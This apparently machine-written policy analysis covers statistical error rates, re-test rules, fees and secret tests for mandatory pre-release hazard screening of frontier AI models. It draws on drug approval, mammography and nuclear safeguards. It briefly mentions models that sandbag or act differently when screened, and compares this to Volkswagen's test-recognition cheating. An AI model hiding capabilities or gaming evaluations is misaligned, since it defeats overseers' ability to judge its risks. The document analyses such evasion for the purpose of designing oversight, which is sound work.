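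An AI mandate could adopt drug regulation's fixed error rate, duty to report every attempt and three levels of review for changes. The approach to evidence would be harder to transfer. A drug company has to show that a drug has an effect, whereas an AI developer seeking clearance has to show that a model lacks an ability, and failed attempts to elicit it may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Patients also take the same molecule that was tested in the trials, while users of a released model can add tools, prompts and computing power that it did not have in the test. Finally, two AI tests that share an elicitation method are less independent than two drug trials run by separate hospitals.

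### Breast-cancer screening

Mammography has well-measured error rates, and most of the people screened are healthy. Participation is voluntary, but the programmes are large enough to show how false alarms build up over repeated rounds.

*National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (Lehman et al., 2017) analysed more than a million American examinations and found a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 88.9%. Radiologists recalled 116 women in every thousand for further tests, and about five of those 116, or roughly 4%, had cancer. Mammography's error rates are similar to those assumed for screening AI models, and it would be useless if every recall led straight to surgery instead of further tests.

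A recall leads first to more images, and only some women then need a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for examination. About a quarter of the women whom radiologists referred for biopsy had cancer. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first test because the next step is fairly cheap and the irreversible step comes last.

A healthy woman screened for breast cancer every year risks a false alarm each time. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho et al., 2022) estimated that over ten years of annual digital mammography, 56% of women would have at least one false recall and 12% at least one false recommendation for biopsy. With screening every two years, the figures were 38% and 7%. If each annual round had an independent false-alarm rate of 11%, about 69% of women would have at least one false recall over ten years. The study's figure is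 lower partly because some women have breast tissue that is hard to read and get several false alarms, while others get none.

An expert panel set minimum standards for American radiologists that cover both types of error (Carney et al., 2010). It proposed extra training for any radiologist whose sensitivity was below 75% or whose specificity was outside the range of 88% to 95%. High specificity is good in itself, but the panel included an upper limit because a radiologist who almost never recalls anyone is probably missing cancers.

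Breast cancer screening is repeated at fixed intervals. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening women every two years from age 40 to 74, while the British programme invites women every three years from age 50. More frequent testing finds some cancers earlier but also causes more false alarms, and no trial has established which interval is best.

Cancer screening programmes can measure their false clearances because cancer registries record tumours that appear between screening rounds. In 2012, an independent British panel led by Michael Marmot estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from age 50 would prevent 43 breast cancer deaths and lead to the diagnosis of 129 cancers that would never have troubled the women. Those diagnoses are correct, but the patients gain nothing from them. Similarly, a test can correctly flag a model as hazardous even though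 nobody would have misused it.

An agency could copy cancer screening's staged follow-up, its upper and lower limits, and its practice of reporting how often a participant gets a false alarm over many rounds. For a developer with ten benign versions to release, the chance of at least one false alarm matters more than the rate per test. But AI screening has no equivalent of a biopsy, which usually settles whether a woman has cancer, and no record of a million examinations to learn from. Unlike a tumour, a model may also change its behaviour because it is being screened.

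### Nuclear safeguards

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons, which the state may be trying to hide. Safeguards agreements make these inspections compulsory for nearly all states without nuclear weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly what a state would need for one bomb, including losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. If the plutonium is in a form ready for use, the agency aims to detect the loss of that amount within about a month. It has traditionally planned inspections for a detection probability of 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the other safeguards in place, and a false-alarm probability of 5% or less.

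These targets determine how many items an inspector checks. If a store has N containers and a state would have to empty d of them to obtain a significant quantity, the number to check at random is about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where β is the permitted chance of missing the diversion. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. Taking 8 kg means emptying four. The inspector must check 88 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one, 32 for a 50% chance and only 11 for a 20% chance. A state could instead take a little from every container, so inspectors also measure some of them more precisely.

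In plants that process plutonium in bulk, measurement error can make the targets unreachable by accounting alone, as Marvin Miller explained in a 1990 paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and the standard error of its annual balance is 1%, or 80 kg. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, inspectors can raise an alarm only if more than about 132 kg appears to be missing. If someone has taken 8 kg, the inspectors will raise an alarm 6% of the time, barely more often than if nothing is missing. For a 90% chance of detection, the loss would have to be about 234 kg, enough for 29 bombs by the agency's measure.

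Drawing up the balance every month reduces the amount of material each measurement covers, but creates twelve chances of a false alarm a year. If each balance has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, 46% of years would have at least one. Keeping the yearly chance to 5% requires a monthly chance of about 0.4%. The agency also relies on seals, cameras and on-site inspectors, so its chance of detecting a diversion is higher than accounting alone would give.

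Nobody can measure that chance directly because few states are known to have diverted material, so the record consists of individual cases. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than calculations predicted. After a review, Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg, and the IAEA found no sign of diversion. In North Korea in 1992, inspectors' samples did not match the government's declaration, and the alarm proved correct.

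The most serious miss was in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly verified the nuclear material Iraq had declared while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium elsewhere. Better sampling of the declared stores would not have revealed this effort. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. A screen for AI models would similarly miss a hazardous model that falls below the compute threshold or that its developer never submits.

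After a bad result, IAEA inspectors first look for an innocent explanation, such as material stuck in pipes, and may measure again. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot close a plant over a bad result. AI agencies could also distinguish an anomaly from a finding of guilt. Like the IAEA, they could state the probability of detecting a specific danger within a specific time, and assume that the inspected party may cheat.

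Nuclear material accounting has no equivalent in AI. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by comparing what entered a plant with what left and what remains, but no similar calculation can reveal an ability that a model's testers failed to find. Random checks are also less informative for AI. An inspector who finds one empty container has exposed the whole diversion, but an agency that finds one hazardous model among 200 from different developers learns little about the others.

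Within one developer's line of models, spot checks could work better. If four of 24 versions were hazardous, testing ten at random would have a 91% chance of including at least one of them. This chance of detection would deter a developer if one confirmed finding led to a re-test of the whole line, though a re-test would not recall a version whose weights were already public.

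## Choosing error rates and re-test rules for a mandate

Setting error rates for a mandate requires weighing false clearances against false alarms. The cost ratio, L, is the number of false alarms judged to be as bad as one false clearance. If L is 100, clearing one hazardous model is as bad as wrongly holding back 100 benign ones.

Let p be the probability that a model is hazardous, given its test result. If the agency releases the model, the expected cost is p times the cost of a false clearance. If it holds the model back, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Release is the cheaper choice when

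p/(1 − p) ≤ 1/L

The left side is the post-test odds that the model is hazardous. Kaur rearranges the rule to show how strong a clean result must be: its likelihood ratio can be no higher than 1/(L × prior odds). *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the same rule for factories deciding whether to approve a production process.

In the example of 200 models, four of them hazardous, the odds that a model is hazardous are 1 to 49 before screening. A flag raises them to 1 to 2.7, and a clearance lowers them to 1 to 465. The result should therefore change the agency's decision only if L is between about 2.7 and 465. The agency should release even flagged models if L is below that range, and hold back even cleared ones if L is above it. The table gives the expected loss under three policies, counting each false alarm as 1.

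| L | Release every model | Hold every model | Follow the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 196 | 10 |
| 10 | 40 | 196 | 14 |
| 100 | 400 | 196 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 196 | 410 |

At L = 1,000, a pass justifies release only if it lowers the odds of a hazardous capability to 1:1,000. With the same specificity, this requires a sensitivity of about 95%.

The agency does not need a precise value of L, since estimates of 5 and 400 lead to the same decisions here. But the range of L that leads to the same decisions depends on the base rate. If eight of 15 frontier models are hazardous, the odds that a cleared model is hazardous are still about 1 to 8, and the agency should hold it back whenever L is above 8. At L = 100, the screen would need a sensitivity above 99% for a pass to justify release.

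Kaur's own example also uses L = 100 and starts from even odds. Shifting the odds by a factor of 100 from a given harm rate towards half that rate takes 915 clean trials if the given rate is 1% and 9,204 if it is 0.1%. If the prior odds that a model is hazardous are 1 to 49, the same formula gives only 142 and 1,426 trials, because most of the reassurance comes from hazardous models being rare.

### Setting the cut-off from the cost ratio

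An agency that knows roughly what L is can choose the cut-off to suit it. If the scores of benign and hazardous models follow two bell curves of equal width, as in earlier examples, the cheapest cut-offs are these:

| L | Sensitivity | Benign models flagged | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 2% | 12 |
| 100 | 96% | 11% | 39 |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 33% | 90 |

At L = 1,000, the screen is now worth using because it costs less than half as much as holding every model, but it flags a third of benign models.

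The last row is probably too optimistic because it assumes bell curves. If 5% of hazardous models always pass, because they sandbag or because the testers' methods never bring out the ability, a clearance cannot lower the odds that a model is hazardous below about 1 to 980. If L is higher than that, no cut-off or number of repetitions can justify a release, and the agency would have to find a different kind of test.

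Chance errors near the threshold are easier to deal with. Jiang and Yang point out that a process exactly at the required level has about a 50% chance of approval if the factory simply compares its estimate with the requirement. They add a safety margin that grows with L and shrinks as the sample gets larger. Suppose a model counts as hazardous if it succeeds in at least half of its attempts, L is 100, and all success rates are equally likely before testing. After 20 attempts, the agency should release the model only if it succeeded four times or fewer (20%). After 500 attempts, the agency could release a model that succeeded in almost 45% of them. More trials therefore mainly help developers whose models are benign but close to the threshold.

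### What goes into the cost ratio

An estimate of L has to include the harm from misuse, the harm from delay, and the benefits of legitimate uses that society loses when the agency holds back a hazardous model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a hazardous model brings a 1% chance of an attack that costs $200 billion, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Holding back any model costs its developer and users $20 million. The net cost of a false clearance is then $1.98 billion, and L is 99. If the chance of an attack were 0.1%, L would be 9. Nobody has good data on that chance, so estimates of L can easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

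L also depends on whether attackers could get a similar model elsewhere. If they could, and a hold would therefore prevent only a tenth of the $2 billion in harm, the net cost of a false clearance would fall to $180 million and L would fall from 99 to 9. But legitimate users could switch to that model too. If that reduced the cost of a hold to $5 million, L would be 39.

Anthropic made a version of this argument when the government suspended Fable 5, saying that its safeguards brought the model's risks down to the level of models already in use. The argument becomes dangerous if every developer can use it, because each release makes the next one look harmless by comparison, even though an agency that held back all of them would have prevented the harm. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one internal check on this. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the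 risk a model adds to what others already pose, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

Defensive use matters most in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, many allied governments were relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems when the June order cut them off. Some of the damage may outlast the order. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, took the episode as a warning against depending on foreign technology.

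Agencies will tend to underestimate such losses if they count only incidents. deVadoss proves that, for AI systems a regulator can withdraw in favour of human work, a measure that counts the system's failures but not the cost of its replacement always favours withdrawal. By the same reasoning, an agency that reports only the harm done by released models will look better the more models it blocks.

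The length of a hold affects both sides of the ratio. An 18-day hold, like the one on Fable, is much less disruptive than a ban. But if the model returns unchanged, the hold has prevented only 18 days of possible harm. A short hold is most useful if testers use the time to learn more, the developer adds safeguards, or defenders repair the flaws the model can find.

### Disagreements about acceptable error

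The proposals from Amodei and Hassabis differ on how soon anyone should be able to block a release. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favours a US-led international forum, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator cannot block a model under OpenAI's proposal for domestic rules. Each of these positions on authority also implies a view about which error is worse.

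Supporters of approval regulation would block any model until its developer shows that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a scheme, based mainly on how the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft. Its best argument is that some harm is irreversible. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine without testing it for toxicity, and more than 100 people died before officials had collected the remaining 234 gallons. Officials could not recall an open-weight model this way, because nobody can collect every copy.

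No finite test reduces the probability of danger to zero, so a rule against releasing anything that testers "cannot rule out" as dangerous needs to specify an acceptable probability to be workable. Kaur considers harm rates below about one in 72,000 beyond the reach of realistic testing. For those rates, the rule would be a permanent ban unless some other kind of evidence could rule out the danger. *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable experiments among five major challenges to its scheme.

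Others worry more about false alarms. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who warned that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley." Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, accepts reviews if they take days or weeks. Statistics also support this concern, since 73% of flags in the example are wrong, which would erode trust in the correct ones.

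But making alarms rare enough to be credible means missing more hazardous models. In the earlier example, getting 90% of flags right required a much higher cut-off, which reduced sensitivity to 43%. That trade reduces the total cost only if L is below about 5. Krishna's demand for speed is easier to meet, because speed makes each false alarm less damaging without letting more hazardous models through. Hatheway (2026) also argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that independent testing helps innovation by building trust, citing an international survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. The survey shows that many people distrust AI, but it doesn't show that testing would overcome that distrust.

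A third group would replace pass-or-fail decisions with graded responses. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests fines for releasing models with inadequate safeguards, bans on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Developers themselves follow similar logic when they release flagged models with extra safeguards.

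Allowing release with safeguards, as a middle option between free release and a hold, can greatly reduce the total loss. Suppose L is 10, safeguards on a benign model cause a tenth of the loss that a hold would, and safeguards prevent 80% of the harm from a hazardous model. The agency should then release a model freely if the odds that it is hazardous are below 1 to 80, require safeguards if they are between 1 to 80 and about 1 to 2, and hold it if they are higher. Under these limits, one flag from the example screen leads to safeguards and two independent flags lead to a hold. If the agency follows them and tests every flagged model twice, its expected loss is about 6, compared with 14 if it holds every flagged model after one test.

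This result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent only 20% of the harm, the middle option is best only for odds between 1 to 20 and 1 to 9, and a single flag should lead to a hold. With open weights, the middle option is barely available because users can remove the safeguards. Hatheway also raises the political objection that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight. The same objection would apply to a scale of responses that never reaches a hold in practice.

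The last position is to wait before making a pass mandatory. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would require a pass only after experience had shown that the test works, and *Certified Safe* treats improving evaluation techniques as an urgent task to complete before approval rules begin. A law that demanded 95% sensitivity today would invite false precision, because nobody has measured the sensitivity of a frontier screen. Developers might also meet the requirement by validating the test on models whose hazardous capabilities are easy to detect.

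However, officials who decline to set a rate still choose one in effect each time they decide whether to release a model. If they release a model that the example screen flagged, they are acting as if L were below 2.7. Hassabis gives no end date or measure of success for the voluntary phase, so it could last indefinitely. A legislature could avoid both problems by setting the cost ratio, or a range for it, and requiring developers to publish results on positive controls from the start. The agency could then calculate the error limits once it had measured the test's sensitivity.

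### When a hazardous model is worth submitting

The calculations so far treat the set of submitted models as fixed, but developers decide what to submit based partly on the error rates.

Aleksey Tetenov (2016), in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing*, analysed approval tests as a way to discourage bad applications. If approval is worth V to the applicant and an attempt costs c, an applicant who knows its product should fail still gains by applying when the chance of passing exceeds c/V. To deter such applicants, a regulator must therefore keep the chance of wrongful approval at or below c/V.

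Suppose a release is worth $500 million to a developer and a test attempt costs $5 million, which makes c/V 1%. The example screen passes 10% of hazardous models, so a developer with a hazardous model can expect a profit of $45 million from applying. To deter that developer, the agency would have to reduce the false clearance rate to 1% or raise the cost of an attempt to $50 million.

Free retries weaken the deterrent much further. If the developer pays $5 million once for ten attempts, and the errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of passing and an expected profit of about $321 million. The agency would have to keep the false-clearance rate of each attempt to about 0.1% to remove that profit. If the developer must pay $5 million for every attempt, the limit on each attempt's rate stays at c/V, because a developer who would not gain from the first attempt would not gain from later ones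 either.

A flat fee of $50 million would also keep out small developers with benign models. A company whose model is worth $20 million would not apply even if it were certain to pass. The agency could instead set the fee as a share of the developer's expected revenue, or take a deposit and return it if the model passes. In the example, a deposit of about $56 million would deter the developer of a hazardous model, even if applying cost nothing else. The developer of a benign model with a 95% chance of passing would lose $2.8 million on average. But developers would lose the whole deposit if a benign model failed by mistake, so an honest developer with a model near the threshold may hesitate to submit it.

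Approval can also come in stages. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan, Sklar and Soloff, 2022) studies contracts in which stronger evidence earns a more valuable licence. Such a contract deters bad applicants if the expected value of the licence to them is no more than the cost of applying. Suppose a moderately good result allows a limited release worth $50 million, and an excellent one allows a full release worth $500 million. If a hazardous model has an 8% chance of the first and a 0.2% chance of the second, the licence is worth $5 million on average, which equals the cost of applying.

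Deterrence works only on developers who suspect that their model is hazardous. A developer who believes that a hazardous model is benign will apply anyway, and most developers probably know less about their models than drug companies know about drugs that have failed several trials. Deterrence also requires that a model cannot reach the market without the test. If developers can release a model abroad or keep it just below the compute threshold, higher fees may lead them to avoid screening.

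Developers who can choose their evaluator can also raise their chance of passing by picking a lenient one. Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. If three evaluators have false-clearance rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, a developer of a hazardous model would choose the third. Random assignment among the three would reduce its chance of passing from 20% to about 12%.

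### Comparing re-test rules

A mandate can combine several rules for re-testing, which affect the two errors differently.

| Rule | False clearances | False alarms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation test declared in advance | Rise, by an amount that depends on the passes required | Fall sharply | Both tests may make the same mistake |
| Resubmission only after a stated change | Fall, because there are fewer attempts | Persist, because a benign model may have nothing to fix | The change may be cosmetic |
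| Fresh tasks each time | Fall if developers train on old tasks | Uncertain until the agency validates the new tasks | Cost of writing and validating tasks |
| Firm-wide error budget | Stay within a fixed total | Rise with each attempt | Hard on firms with many models |
| Fee for each attempt | Fall if it deters developers of hazardous models | Unchanged for each test | Burdens small developers |
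| Expiry of clearances | Last for less time | Can recur at each renewal | Cannot recall open weights |
| Appeal against a flag | Rise if the appeal frees hazardous models | Fall | Nobody appeals against a clearance |

The confirmation test needs the most careful design. After one flag and one pass, the odds that a model is hazardous are 1 to 26, so release is justified only if L is below 26. The next table compares four ways of clearing a flagged model for release in the 200-model example, assuming that errors are independent. It leaves out the cost of re-testing and the resulting delay.

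| What frees a flagged model | False clearances | False alarms | Cost if L = 10 | Cost if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 9.8 | 14 | 50 |
| A pass in one re-test | 0.76 | 0.5 | 8 | 76 |
| A pass in both of two re-tests | 0.44 | 1.0 | 5 | 45 |
| A pass in any of nine re-tests | 2.61 | almost 0 | 26 | 261 |

Requiring two passes removes about 90% of the false alarms and adds few false clearances. The agency must fix the number of re-tests before it sees any results. *Certified Safe* similarly proposes that, for the first test, the regulator state its requirements and the developer plan experiments to meet them while the model is still in training.

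The re-tests also have to differ from the first test. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether items such as factual claims and computer programs were correct. When the same model judged an item repeatedly, its errors had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote of three such runs was hardly better than a single run. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. An agency that uses a language model to score its tests therefore gains almost nothing by re-running the same model, and using a different model may help less than the agency expects.

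Li and Hai also found that the number of required approvals should rise with the cost ratio multiplied by the prior odds, the same product that appears in Kaur's formula. Choosing that number by cost reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for the correlations brought the reduction to 16%. These gains may not carry over to hazard screening, because the study used ordinary tasks with known answers.

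Requiring a change before resubmission stops developers from resubmitting the same model until it passes by chance, but it is unfair to developers whose models were wrongly flagged. They have no dangerous ability to remove and may have to damage a good model to qualify for a re-test. The rule is therefore fairer after a confirmation test has eliminated most of the false alarms. The agency can verify that a model has changed by comparing digital fingerprints of the old and new versions, but this does not show whether the change removed the dangerous ability.

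Developers may also describe the change, or the model's intended use, in a way that leads to easier tests. deVadoss analyses a company that declares how customers will use its system and pays a penalty if actual use differs. No finite penalty makes the company perfectly honest, but a larger one lowers the limit on how much risk it can hide. In the general case, quadrupling the penalty halves that limit.

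New tasks protect against training on the test. Hassabis suggests renewing evaluations about every three months and eventually having the standards body write hidden tests without the developers' help. The agency would need to run each new set on positive controls and benign models to know whether a change in results came from the models or the tasks. Keeping some hidden tasks from the previous set would make results easier to compare across sets.

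If the agency set the same total error budget for every firm, a firm with 24 models would face much stricter tests for each model than a firm with one. If the agency instead set a separate budget for each model, total false clearances could grow with the number of models.

Expiry dates limit how long a false clearance lasts. deVadoss proposes that approval lapse on a stated date, or earlier if the system no longer matches the version tested. With yearly tests and independent errors, a hazardous model that has a 10% chance of passing each test has a 1% chance of passing the first two. But a benign model has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm over five yearly tests, as calculated earlier. The agency can reduce the harm from a false alarm by leaving the model on sale during the confirmation tests, unless the first result suggests an urgent danger.

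Appeals can correct false alarms that come from a mistake in the test rather than from chance. In the Fable dispute, for example, the main question was whether weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic's framework would let developers challenge a decision through fast judicial review. It also suggests that emergency measures could lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

Because only developers of flagged models appeal, appeals can easily add false clearances. Suppose appeals clear 60% of the wrongly flagged models and 10% of the rightly flagged ones. False alarms in the example fall from 9.8 to 3.9, and false clearances rise from 0.40 to 0.76. Appeals are then worthwhile only if L is below about 16. For them to be worthwhile at L = 100, the appeal body could clear no more than 1.6% of the hazardous models it reviews. A mandate could partly offset this bias by letting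 independent evaluators challenge clearances, especially since Anthropic's framework would already allow them to publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report.

### Secret tests and accountability

An agency can keep its test tasks secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them, but developers then cannot easily check whether the agency treated them fairly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for compulsory testing since 2023, wants the process to be transparent and independent. A reader commenting below his *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* warns that AI developers could cheat on a published test as Volkswagen did when it programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. The commenter concludes that tests must be secret and keep changing, but adds that some people will see such tests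 as unaccountable and corrupt.

Just Security describes a climate in which people already suspect senior officials of choosing favourites for personal and political reasons. A secret test that blocked one company and passed its rival would strengthen that suspicion, even if both verdicts were right.

The agency can reduce such suspicion without revealing its tasks by announcing its danger threshold, cut-off, number of trials, assumed base rate and cost ratio before it tests a model. Afterwards it can publish how often the test flagged the positive controls and how often it flagged benign reference models. Kaur proposes a reporting template with most of these items, as well as hidden test collections maintained by independent bodies. Current reporting falls well short of this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact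 counts of both harmful results and trials.

In deVadoss's sealed audit, the auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the chosen sample without revealing it. An agency could publish such a code for its tasks and scoring rules before a test, then release the tasks and rules themselves once it had stopped using them. Outsiders could check them against the code to confirm that the agency had not changed the rules after seeing the results.

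Some tasks, especially in biology, will be too dangerous to publish even after the agency has retired them. A court could appoint experts with security clearance to examine these tasks on a flagged developer's behalf. The agency could also hide model names from the scorers and mix in answers from reference models it has already tested. If the scorers flagged a reference model known to be benign, a developer would have grounds for appeal without seeing the tasks.
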